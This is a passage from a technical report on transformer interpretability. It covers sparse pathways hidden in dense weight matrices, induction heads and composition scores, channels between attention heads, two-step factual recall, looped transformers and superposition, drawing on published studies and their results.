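$$W_2 = 8\,h_3h_1^\top + 4\,h_4h_2^\top + 2\,h_1h_3^\top + h_2h_4^\top$$

In the ordinary coordinates, the structure is invisible:

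$$W_1=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}15&-9&-5&3\\3&-5&-9&15\\5&-3&-15&9\\9&-15&-3&5\end{pmatrix}\qquad W_2=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}15&9&5&3\\-9&-15&-3&-5\\5&3&15&9\\-3&-5&-9&-15\end{pmatrix}$$

Neither matrix has a zero entry. Both have singular values 8, 4, 2 and 1, and therefore full rank, 4. They are also unrelated in the sense that their cosine similarity is exactly zero when each is written as a list of 16 numbers.

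The input $h_1$ overlaps with only one reading direction in $W_1$, so the first layer outputs $h_2$. This output overlaps with only one reading direction in $W_2$, so the second layer outputs $4h_4$. In coordinates, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ becomes $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ and then $(2,-2,-2,2)$. Deleting the other three components from each matrix, leaving only $h_2h_1^\top$ and $4h_4h_2^\top$, doesn't change the output for this input.

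Deleting individual weights has a very different effect. Setting the top-left entry of $W_1$ to zero changes the final output from $(2,-2,-2,2)$ to about $(-5.0,\ 2.2,\ -4.3,\ 3.4)$. No entry of $W_1$ is safe to remove, because every coordinate of $h_1$ is nonzero. Removing even one of the smallest entries, which have magnitude $\tfrac34$, shifts one coordinate of the first layer's output by $\tfrac38$, and that coordinate's magnitude is only $\tfrac12$. Someone who looked for the pathway by ablating weights one at a time would conclude that it was spread over the whole matrix.

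The pathway also runs through the smallest singular value of $W_1$, so LASER would delete it first.

Whether the computation is sparse depends on the input as well as the matrices. The input $(1,0,0,0)$ equals $\tfrac12(h_1+h_2+h_3+h_4)$, so it overlaps equally with every reading direction and activates all eight components.

### Virtual weights and shared coordinates

The example passes the first layer's output straight to the second, but in a transformer the second layer reads the whole residual stream. With the same two matrices, the stream ends up as

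$$(I+W_2)(I+W_1)\,x \;=\; x + W_1x + W_2x + W_2W_1x$$

which for $h_1$ is $h_1 + h_2 + 8h_3 + 4h_4$. The original $h_1$ is still in the stream when the second layer reads it, so the component $8h_3h_1^\top$ now responds too, and three of the eight components are at work. The two-layer pathway still delivers $4h_4$, and a later layer that reads only along $h_4$ would receive it undisturbed by the rest.

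Elhage and colleagues call products like $W_2W_1$ virtual weights. For any two layers, however far apart, the virtual weight is the later layer's input matrix times the earlier layer's output matrix, $W_I W_O$. It describes how strongly the later layer responds to what the earlier one wrote. In GPT-2 Small, the virtual weight between the neurons of two MLP blocks is a 3,072-by-3,072 matrix with over 9.4 million entries, but its rank is at most 768 because everything passes through the 768-dimensional residual stream. A later section explains how more pathways than dimensions can share the stream.

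Virtual weights exist because all layers use the same coordinates for the stream. Rotating the stream changes the entries of every matrix that touches it but leaves the virtual weights alone. If $R$ is the rotation, the output matrix becomes $RW_O$, the input matrix becomes $W_IR^\top$, and their product is

$$W_I R^\top R\, W_O = W_I W_O$$

An arrow between two layers in a circuit diagram is therefore better thought of as a large part of a virtual weight than as an entry in either layer's matrix. If you rotated one layer's output matrix and left the other matrices unchanged, all of that layer's connections to later layers would change.

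A long-range pathway also needs the layers in between to preserve its direction. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of a model erase directions instead. Certain MLP neurons write almost exactly the negative of the direction they read, which may remove information that is no longer needed. Layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each block, is less of an obstacle because most of its effect can be merged into the neighbouring weights, leaving only a scale factor that varies with the input.

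Heads can also interfere less with each other by writing to different subspaces. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that heads that attend to the previous token mostly do this, though the pattern is weak.

### Why sparsity on a single input proves nothing

There is a serious objection to treating any of this as evidence about trained models. Take any matrix $W$ and any input $x$ of length one, and form the single component $(Wx)\,x^\top$. Applied to $x$, it gives

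$$(Wx)\,x^\top x = Wx$$

which is exactly the matrix's own output. This works for a random matrix as well as for a trained one. You can repeat the trick at each layer, so every input to every stack of matrices has a "pathway" with one component per layer. The fact that a few components reproduce a model's output on one prompt therefore says nothing about what the model has learned.

The trick usually fails on a second input $y$, because the component $(Wx)\,x^\top$ outputs $(x\cdot y)\,Wx$, which is a multiple of $Wx$ even when the correct output $Wy$ points in another direction. More generally, $k$ rank-one components can output at most $k$ independent directions. If $W$ has full rank and the inputs span $n$ independent directions, the correct outputs do too, so no fixed set of fewer than $n$ components can produce all of them.

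So the claim about small pathways is meaningful if one fixed set of components serves many inputs. The number of components needed depends on how many directions the inputs vary in, not on how many inputs there are. A thousand prompts that differ along three directions need only three components, while a thousand random vectors would need all 768. A circuit may need fewer if it only has to preserve the part of the output that matters for a task. Lee's single-text measurements of attention scores are open to a mild version of the objection.

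It also helps if the candidate components come from the weights. The components in the worked example are the singular vectors of $W_1$ and $W_2$, which are unique up to sign because no two singular values in either matrix are equal. An attention head in GPT-2 Small likewise has 64 singular directions in its query-key matrix before anyone picks a prompt. A researcher can still choose which of the 64 to keep, but can't design a new one to fit the input. (Parameter decomposition, which the report covers later, learns the components instead.)

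### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues found one of the clearest two-layer pathways in small attention-only models, which have no MLP blocks. Some second-layer heads in these models complete repeated text. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once and the text reaches "Harry" again, such an induction head makes "Potter" more likely. The mechanism has two steps:

1. At the first "Potter", a first-layer head attends to the previous token and writes information about "Harry" into the stream at the position of "Potter".
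2. At the second "Harry", the induction head looks for an earlier position that carries information about "Harry". It finds "Potter" and copies it into the prediction.

In the attention score between the current position $i$ and an earlier position $j$, the pathway appears as the term

$$x_i^\top\, W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)}\, x_{j-1}$$

where $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ determines where a head attends and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ determines what it moves. The term is large when the current token matches the one just before position $j$. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the first head's output enters through the second head's keys. Q-composition and V-composition are the same thing for queries and values. The two matrices have quite different jobs, and only their product has to match a token with itself.

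"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports that the only strong connection between heads in its two-layer model was K-composition with a single first-layer head (the diagram of these scores was later corrected). The induction heads still attended to the right places when the model ran on random tokens repeated three times. Random sequences have none of the regularities of ordinary text, so the same two heads must be applying a general rule. This is a good answer to the triviality objection, at least for whole heads.

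Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, looked for such connections in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, using only their weights. For a writing matrix $W$ and a reading matrix $R$, Wang computes

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This is the score that Elhage and colleagues used for pairs of heads, extended to any pair of model parts. If the two matrices have random orientations in a stream with $d$ dimensions, the average of $C^2$ is exactly $1/d$.

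In untrained models, the connections between heads are at chance level. In two Pythia models, 61–84% of the query and key connections were clearly above chance within the first thousand training steps. In GPT-2 Small, a known previous-token head in layer 4 had the strongest key connection to each of the model's five induction heads. The connections that were unusually strong for their type spanned a median of five layers, so much of the matching between writers and readers is between distant layers.

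Neurons show the same kind of matching. In GPT-2 Small, 78,861 pairs of neurons have a cosine of at least 0.23 in absolute value between the direction one neuron writes and the direction the other reads. Chance predicts essentially none. On natural text, the activations of the most closely matched pairs (a cosine of at least 0.5) had a median correlation of 0.31 in absolute value, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. These correlations are useful evidence because, as Wang notes, the weights alone show which channels a model could use, but not which it actually uses.

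However, the two-head explanation is incomplete for a full model. When Wang froze the outputs of the five induction heads in GPT-2 Small at their average values, the model lost 60.8% of its advantage on repeated random text. Freezing a group of 30 heads that included those five removed 94.7%, while freezing random groups of the same size removed a median of 1.9%. Many of the other 25 heads had little effect on their own, so they probably act as backups.

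Wang also deleted two directions from the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-6.9B, which destroyed 89.5% of the model's copying ability. But the deletion also raised the loss on ordinary text by 8.6 nats (units of prediction error), while guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a total loss of only about 10.8 nats. The two directions seem to matter for nearly everything the model does, which makes this result weaker evidence for a small pathway. The same procedure was more selective in GPT-2 Small, where it removed 92.3% of the copying ability and raised the loss by 1.6 nats.

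### Narrow channels between heads

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) examined three connections between attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Two of them used one or two rank-one components of each head. The paper found no such small channel for the third, which links a previous-token head to an induction head. This is probably because an induction head has to match any token, so the link has to carry the previous token's identity, which takes many dimensions.

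The model uses the two narrow channels for a task called indirect object identification, such as predicting "Mary" after "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues (2023) had already traced the heads involved. A duplicate-token head detects that "John" appears twice. Inhibition heads use this signal to make a later mover head attend less to "John", so that it copies "Mary" instead.

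Merullo and colleagues first computed the composition score for whole heads, but pairs of heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. The worked example shows how this can happen. The score for $W_1$ and $W_2$ is 0.757, and most of it comes from the pathway through the two largest singular values, which turns $h_4$ into $64h_3$. Deleting $h_2h_1^\top$ destroys the pathway from $h_1$, yet the score rises slightly, to 0.760.

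They then split each head's output-value matrix into its 64 rank-one components and scored each one. In one inhibition head in layer 8, a single component's score with the mover head was five standard deviations above the average for the inhibition head's components. A single component also dominated each of the other inhibition heads, and the duplicate-token head used two.

To test whether these channels matter, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value at a time to zero. They measured how much more the mover head attended to the correct name than to the first mention of the wrong one. Removing the best-scoring component of an inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7–14%, though one of the four heads had little effect on its own. Such modest effects are expected when several heads do the same job in parallel.

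To find out what the channel carries, a second experiment replaced an inhibition head's output with a chosen amount of its component's writing direction, bypassing the head's own reading of the text. Turning the amount up or down switched which name the mover head avoided. The direction encodes position ("avoid the first name" or "avoid the second") rather than the name itself, which explains how one component can serve prompts with many different names.

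Swapping the contents of the inhibition channels between nearly identical prompts had a less complete effect on the model's final answer. It reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 97.5% on the paper's measure, but the model switched to the other name in only 35% of cases.

The model also uses the same channels in a different task, where a prompt lists several objects, repeats all but one and asks for the missing one. Three inhibition components were enough to direct the mover head to different items, and each item had its own region in a three-dimensional space. With about nine or ten items, the regions became small and started to break up. With three objects, setting the three components to suit the correct answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86%. These components are therefore part of a more general mechanism for picking items from a list, and the mechanism's few dimensions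 may partly explain why the model handles long lists badly.

### Do the same components serve many prompts?

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, tested this more systematically. They looked at the query-key matrices in GPT-2 Small. Each attention score is a sum of 64 terms, one for each singular direction:

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(x_i\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot x_j)$$

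They recorded which terms accounted for the attention score whenever a head put more than half of its attention on one token. Usually 20 or fewer terms were enough, and often two or three. The counts were also small on unrelated text from a general dataset.

The same terms recurred across 256 prompts with 106 different names. One inhibition head kept using a set of about six, and a previous-token head mainly used one. A duplicate-token head used a broad range, which makes sense because it has to compare whole token identities. The narrow inhibition channel and the wide induction link show the same contrast. A pathway seems to be wider when it has to carry a word's identity than when it carries a simple signal.

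Franco and Crovella also removed the part of an earlier head's output that lay in the few directions a later head was using. The edits barely changed the stream, since the cosine similarity between the original and edited versions was generally above 0.999. Even so, almost all of the edits made the model worse at the task, while strengthening the same signals made it better.

Their way of counting can understate how many terms matter, because it treats terms that cancel out as noise. Suppose the terms are 5, 4, −4 and −3, so the score is 2. The first term alone exceeds the total, so the count is one, even though the other three matter just as much. A small count could therefore partly reflect cancellation.

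Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) tested the triviality objection with a control in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. Using a measure that takes the size of every term into account, they found that the terms became much more concentrated as Pythia-160M trained. When they randomly rotated the singular vectors, keeping the rank and all the singular values the same, this concentration disappeared. So it comes from a match between particular directions in the weights and particular activations, which was missing according to the objection.

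One to four singular directions were typically enough in the heads they studied, by a count that again lets terms cancel. Those heads all belonged to a known circuit for the names task, and some were much less sparse than others. The largest terms often came from the smallest singular values, as with $h_2h_1^\top$ in the worked example, so low rank can't explain the sparsity.

Why would training line up singular vectors with features in the first place? Franco and colleagues studied a toy model with 20 features in 10 dimensions and an attention head that should respond only when feature $a$ is in the query token and feature $b$ is in the key token. The head needs $a^\top W_{QK}\,b$ to be large and the same product for other pairs to be small. This pulls $W_{QK}\,b$ towards $a$, and $W_{QK}^\top a$ towards $b$. Applying both steps gives

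$$W_{QK}^\top W_{QK}\, b \approx \text{constant} \times b$$

which is the defining property of a singular vector. They prove that the alignment is exact in an idealised case with one such pair and features spread evenly in all directions. In their simulations it also held approximately when the spread was about as uneven as in GPT-2. The result assumes that the model represents features as directions, and it is less clear what happens when a head has to respond to more features than it has dimensions.

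A stricter test is to fix one set of components for a whole task. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, did this in GPT-2 Small. They gave every singular direction in every attention head and MLP block an adjustable weight between 0 and 1. They then trained these weights to preserve the model's predictions while keeping as few directions as possible, with the model itself frozen. "Exact match" is how often the reduced model's answer agrees with the original's:

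| Task | Directions kept | Accuracy before and after | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.79 → 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Gender of a pronoun | 3.2% | 0.77 → 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Predicting a larger number | 4.8% | not reported | 0.33 |

The first two results support the idea of a fixed set fairly well, and the third doesn't. The sets also aren't tiny, since GPT-2 Small has roughly 37,000 singular directions on this way of counting, and 8.7% of that is around 3,000. Outside the query-key matrices, Ahmad and colleagues fed the remaining directions activations from an altered prompt with a different answer, rather than deleting them. Their test therefore shows that those directions don't need to carry information about the answer, but not that the model could do without them.

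An analysis of a single mover head shows how one dense matrix can hold several pathways. One of the matrix's singular directions separates names from actions, another responds strongly to names, and a third responds to the first token of any text.

Newer methods trace a separate circuit for each prompt. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for the smallest set of earlier model parts, and the smallest subspace, without which a head would not have attended to a given token. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) refined this approach and applied it to GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and the larger Gemma-2 2B. Most of the signals found used only one singular direction. Automatically generated descriptions reliably fitted 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small, but only 31% in Gemma.

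Their results also show that the components a model uses for a task can vary with the prompt. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit for the names task depends heavily on which name comes first, while in Pythia it depends more on small changes in wording. Across four languages, the models reused many of the same heads but often sent different signals between them, and related languages had more similar circuits. A small set of rank-one components can serve many prompts of the same form, but what people consider a single behaviour may use several such sets.

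## What follows from each layer having its own weights?

Having separate weights for each layer doesn't prevent small circuits, because two layers can pass a signal along without having similar matrices. Separate weights do affect what a model can learn and how many times it has to learn the same thing.

Separate weights let each layer do a different job, as the layers containing the two heads of an induction circuit do. A model that ran a single layer repeatedly could also have such a circuit, but that layer would have to contain both heads and run both on every pass. Separate weights also provide more storage, since giving both halves of a model the same weights would halve the number of parameters in its layers.

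The drawback is that a layer can apply its stored knowledge only to what earlier layers have computed. Suppose the MLP in layer 10 stores the fact that John Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono. If the model identifies John Lennon as the subject of a question by layer 6, layer 10 can supply the answer. If it identifies him only in layer 15, it can't use the fact because layer 10 has already run. The model therefore needs two copies of a fact that some questions require early and others require late. The same is true of skills, such as looking up a name in the prompt.

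### Two-step questions in pretrained models

Completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" takes two steps, or hops. The model has to find the performer, John Lennon (the bridge entity), and then his spouse. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 such questions from Wikidata and tested six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families on them. They dropped questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, for example if it also completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". They then compared the questions a model got right with those it got wrong even though it could recall both facts separately.

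To find out when an entity appears in the stream, they used a method called Patchscopes. It copies a vector from the stream into a second prompt that leads the model to describe whatever the vector represents. They looked for the bridge entity at the last token of "the performer of Imagine" and for the final answer at the last token of the question. The table gives the average layer at which each first became readable, and the share of wrong answers that a later experiment corrected:

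| Model | Layers | Bridge, when right | Bridge, when wrong | Answer, when right | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 41–42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 32–36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 39–47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 57–58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 56–66% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 62–63% |

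The bridge appeared before the answer in every model, which fits a two-step process. The timing is weaker evidence about why models fail, because the bridge appeared later on wrong answers in four models but slightly earlier in the other two, and Patchscopes detected it in only 41–78% of cases.

The experiment in the last column is a more direct test. Biran and colleagues took the stream's vector from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the model continue. This "back-patching" runs the early layers a second time, with the bridge entity already in the stream. It corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position. But they counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers gave the right answer, and there are hundreds of pairs, so some of these successes could be luck. Back-patching also gives the model extra layers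 of computation, which might help even if the model could already access every fact it needed.

A model can avoid this problem by writing out the intermediate step. Once "John Lennon" is part of the text, it enters at the first layer, so all the model's facts are available again. Biran and colleagues expect this kind of step-by-step prompting to be far more effective than back-patching for getting right answers.

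### A fact with only one copy

Nobody knows exactly which facts a pretrained model has seen in combination. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) controlled this in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* by training an 8-layer model from scratch on 40,000 invented facts, which linked 2,000 entities through 200 types of relation. The training data contained every fact on its own and many two-step combinations, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a combination.

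The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, when its accuracy on new combinations of the other 95% was at most 9.2%. With about 50 times as much training, this rose to nearly 100%, a delayed generalisation known as grokking. Accuracy on combinations of the 5% was still zero after 2 million steps.

Wang and colleagues then traced the circuit by swapping in vectors from runs on altered inputs. The lower layers look up the first fact and leave the bridge entity in the residual stream at layer 5. The upper layers look up the second fact, so a copy of it has to be stored there too. The model had learned this copy only for facts that had served as a second step in training. For the 5%, the bridge entity still appeared at layer 5, but the upper layers lacked the second fact.

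The model may develop this circuit because it requires storing far fewer facts. In this run, memorising every training example would take 40,000 single facts plus 273,600 combinations, whereas the two-step circuit needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 in total. Training with weight decay, which penalises large weights, in the long run favours the solution that stores less, and Wang and colleagues found that stronger weight decay sped up the change to this circuit.

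Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the model had to compare two entities, for instance by age. It learned to look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers, so one copy of each fact was enough, and it did generalise to facts it had never seen in a comparison. In the second, Wang and colleagues returned to two-step questions and made the last four layers use the same weights as the first four. The model could then combine facts it had previously been unable to combine, although it learned to do this much more slowly than the ordinary combinations.

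Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, studied this remedy in more detail with a dataset of the same design. They trained models that ran the same block of four layers one, two, four or eight times. With one pass, the model failed completely on the unfamiliar combinations. With two passes, it learned to answer them in about 7,000 epochs (runs through the training data), and with four passes in about 2,000. An ordinary 8-layer model, which does as much computation as two passes, stayed at zero accuracy.

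Their account of the failure differs slightly. In their ordinary model, the bridge entity for an unfamiliar combination became readable only at layer 7 or later, which was too late for a second lookup. Wang and colleagues had found it at layer 5. Both problems come from layers having separate weights, and running the block again solves them.

Kohli and colleagues also tested longer chains. A model trained with eight passes learned chains of up to 16 steps and could follow chains of up to 24 when run for more passes, but too many passes made its answers worse. On an earlier version of the data, models guessed the answer from the last few relations, which made them seem able to follow 80 steps. Patching revealed this, so Kohli and colleagues redesigned the data to rule it out.

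### Two-step reasoning in newer models

Pretrained models show a similar split between facts they have used in combination and facts they haven't. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned on invented facts, failed to combine two of those facts but could combine one with a real fact. One plausible reason is that real facts appear in many contexts during pretraining, so the model stores them at several depths. The experiment did not test where the facts were stored.

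Models released in 2025 were clearly better at this. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked them questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death (86, so radon), and they had to answer without writing out any steps. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step and 34% of three-step questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. So separate weights don't make such reasoning impossible. The zero in the controlled experiments applies to facts that a model has never had to combine, and probably few well-known facts in a large training set are like that.

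Missing copies of facts can't be the full explanation, however. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested two-step questions about birth years in which the prompt itself stated all the facts, in seven short sentences. Even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, transformers got only about 50% right, against 33.3% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing. Any layer can look back at the prompt through attention, so the facts were available at every depth. Perhaps these models had learned to look up facts at one depth but not at a later one, though the accuracy results alone can't confirm this.

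### Models that reuse one block

A model that runs the same layers repeatedly is called a looped or recurrent-depth transformer. The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer, which Dehghani and colleagues introduced in 2019. If $f_\theta$ is a block of $L$ layers with weights $\theta$, the model computes

$$x^{(t)} = f_\theta\big(x^{(t-1)}\big), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T$$

A model that runs the same $L$ layers $T$ times has an effective depth of $L \times T$ layers but stores only $L$ layers of weights. Ouro-2.6B, a language model from 2025, runs a stack of 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192. Huginn-0125, from the same year, has two layers at the start, a core of four and two at the end, and repeats only the core. With 16 passes through the core, its effective depth is 68.

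*Looped World Models* (2026) describes the Ouro models as two to three times as parameter-efficient as ordinary models. Kohli and colleagues cite earlier work in which looped models were better at reasoning than ordinary models of the same effective depth, but worse at memorising and at predicting text. One would expect this trade-off if sharing weights makes every fact available at every depth but leaves less room to store facts.

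Looped models are also a natural way to test whether circuits depend on similar weights across layers. Comparing them with ordinary models can show which circuits training tends to produce with and without shared weights. It can't show that a circuit is possible only in a looped model, because an ordinary model could reproduce any looped one by storing the same block several times.

A shared block can also do different things on different passes. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained small looped models to follow a path through a graph. Some models advanced one node per pass and others two. They then froze one of these models and trained a linear map $J$ to adjust the stream just before an extra pass. With one version of $J$, the extra pass moved one node further in 99.6% of cases, compared with 48.2% without $J$. With another version, the pass moved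 two nodes in 98.2% of cases. $J$ treats each token separately and can't look anything up in the graph, so the frozen weights must already have been able to make both moves. This fits the previous section's account, in which one matrix holds many components and the input determines which of them respond.

Much of the effect came through attention. When Wu and colleagues copied only the attention proportions from adjusted runs into unadjusted ones, average accuracy in three graph models rose from 39.2% to 61.6%. A lightly fine-tuned Ouro-2.6B had to track a letter as people passed it on, and the same kind of swap raised its correct answers from 0 to 248 out of 256.

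In the looped models in *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026), a router selects which expert blocks to run, and it selected different ones for the same layer on each pass. These models scaled better than ordinary dense models, while looped models without experts scaled worse. This suggests that models with tied weights benefit from regaining the ability to do different things at different depths.

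### Do looped models have different circuits?

At a coarse level, looped language models look much like ordinary ones. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, measured how evenly each layer spreads its attention and how well its output predicts answers. In ordinary models, these measures change with depth in a typical sequence of stages. In Ouro 1.4B, trained from scratch as a looped model, each pass went through a sequence that closely resembled that of a whole Llama model. Parcae, another looped model, matched an ordinary version of itself with the same parameters but only one pass in training. Huginn did not match any ordinary model that Blayney and colleagues knew of, which they attributed to the way it rescales the residual stream at every layer.

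These are averages over whole layers, so they could hide very different circuits. Part of the resemblance between passes may also be automatic, because the same weights applied to the same vectors must give the same result. In three of the four models that Blayney and colleagues studied, the stream settled into a fixed cycle, with each layer producing almost the same vectors on every pass. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, show how misleading this resemblance can be. They trained 64 small looped models, whose accuracy on inputs longer than those in training ranged from 0 to 100%. In all 50 models with enough solved examples to test, skipping a single pass never spoiled a correct answer. The computation that mattered had happened in the first few passes, where this test can't detect it.

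Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, found a more specific difference by comparing individual concepts in Ouro-2.6B and Huginn with those in Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary model with 64 layers. They computed the average linear effect of the stream at one layer on the stream at a later one, and tested whether a concept was still recoverable across that span. One prompt was "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", which never mentions Italy. In Qwen, "Italy" was still recoverable after 39 layers with different weights. In Ouro, it was recoverable within a pass but not from one pass to the next, even though both passes contained the concept.

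Wang and Reid trace this to Ouro's training, which requires a usable prediction at the end of every pass. Each pass converts its results into a form close to output tokens, and the next pass has to encode them again. So identical weights are neither necessary nor sufficient for a simple linear pathway through the model. The Italy comparison uses a single prompt, and Qwen has ten times as many parameters as Ouro. But across a larger set of experiments, Wang and Reid found the same general kind of reportable, steerable concepts in all three models.

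The clearest differences come from small models trained on artificial tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that sharing weights across layers changed which algorithm models learned for computing the running product of a list of permutations. Ordinary transformers learn to combine neighbouring items in parallel, then pairs of pairs, and so on, which takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds for $n$ items. Looped models, which reuse the same weights on each pass, worked through the list from left to right instead. They covered about $n/T$ positions per pass, where $T$ is the number of passes allowed in training, and this held over an eightfold range of $n/T$.

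*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the internal steps of a looped and an ordinary transformer. Each model received the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order and had to output the node a given number of steps from the start. The looped model ran a 4-layer block eight times, while the ordinary one had 32 separate layers and eight times as many parameters. At a learning rate of 0.001, the looped model solved the task in all five training runs and the ordinary one in none. But at 0.0003, the ordinary model succeeded in four runs out of five, and at 0.0001 each succeeded only once. Most of the gap therefore comes from how easily each model learns the task rather than what it can represent.

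The successful models also solved it differently. In the looped model, the nodes along the path became readable one at a time, a few layers apart. In the ordinary model, on a four-step question, none were readable in the first 25 layers, then all became readable between layers 26 and 30. To check that the looped model used these intermediate nodes, Sesodia and colleagues replaced its state partway through with the state from a question with a different starting node. The model then completed the other question's path.

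Yet the gradual pattern doesn't require shared weights. When the ordinary model was also trained to make predictions at layers 8, 16 and 24, it solved the task in two of five runs at the higher learning rate, and its intermediate nodes also appeared step by step. All of these models have fewer than 26 million parameters, and the task, unlike ordinary text, has a single correct node at every step.

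Nobody seems to have traced the circuits for the same behaviour in a looped and an ordinary language model and compared the circuits' sizes, which would settle the matter. Zhang and colleagues noted in July 2026 that researchers had extended feature-level circuit tracing to image-generating diffusion models but not to looped transformers. The standard tools need some changes first, because deleting a weight from a looped model removes it from every pass. A circuit diagram therefore has to treat each pass through a layer as a separate node, and ablations have to act on the activations of one pass at a time. Wang and Reid's software already unrolls looped models in this way, though they used it to follow concepts rather than to trace circuits.

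## How many circuits can share one set of weights?

In the earlier worked example, a pair of 4-by-4 matrices held four pathways in four dimensions. The pathways did not interfere with one another because their directions were perpendicular. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so GPT-2 Small's residual stream could carry at most 768 signals without interference. A model can carry more if their directions overlap, which causes some interference. How many more depends on whether the model only stores the signals or also computes with them.

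### Storing more features than dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition*, which Elhage and others published in 2022, studied superposition in small ReLU networks trained on artificial data. Each network had to squeeze $N$ features into $D$ dimensions, with $D < N$, and then recover them. If feature $i$ has the value $f_i$ and a direction $w_i$ of length one, the compressed vector and the attempt to read feature $i$ back from it are

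$$h = \sum_j f_j w_j, \qquad w_i\cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} f_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j)$$

The second sum is the interference. Inactive features have $f_j = 0$ and add nothing to it, so superposition works best when few features are active at once.

The smallest case is two features in one dimension. If neither feature is ever negative, they can have the directions $+1$ and $-1$, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$. When only the first is active, $\text{ReLU}(h)$ returns $f_1$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ returns zero, both of which are correct. The method fails only when both features are active, since two features with the value 1 cancel to zero. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a ReLU readout recovers nearly all the variance of both features as they become sparser, while a linear readout never recovers more than half.

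Five features fit into a plane if their directions point to the corners of a pentagon. Each direction then overlaps by 0.31 with its two neighbours and by −0.81 with the other two. The ReLU removes the negative overlaps. Subtracting 0.31 before the ReLU removes the positive overlaps too, but it also lowers an active feature's value from 1 to 0.69.

The number of directions that fit in a $D$-dimensional space with every overlap below a fixed limit grows exponentially with $D$. When four features are active in 768 dimensions, random directions typically produce interference of only about 0.07 (the square root of 4/768).

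Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition if the features are perpendicular but rotated away from the neuron axes, as Shi and colleagues point out. The next section covers Cammarata's case against the superposition explanation.

### From storing to computing

A circuit has to compute new values as well as keep existing ones readable. A layer computes in superposition if it computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a simple task in which a layer takes $N$ features, each 0 or 1, and has to compute the logical AND of every pair.

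One neuron can compute the AND of two features, because $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 only when both inputs are 1. A thousand features have 499,500 pairs, so giving each pair its own neuron would take 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weight 1 and a bias of −1, so that it fires whenever at least two of its features are active. They read the AND of features $a$ and $b$ by averaging all the neurons connected to both.

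Suppose each connection exists with probability 0.05 and the layer has 40,000 neurons. About 100 neurons connect to both $a$ and $b$. If $a$ and a third feature $c$ are active but $b$ is not, the AND of $a$ and $b$ should be 0. About five of the 100 neurons also connect to $c$ and fire incorrectly, so the average output of the 100 is near 0.05, which is easy to tell apart from 1. The layer computes all 499,500 ANDs with about a twelfth as many neurons, provided that few features are active at once.

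Hänni and colleagues prove that the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of $\log N$, or roughly as $\sqrt N$ if the inputs are themselves in superposition. These results describe very large networks. Shi and colleagues note that the first bound contains the eighth power of the logarithm, which is about 25 billion for a million features.

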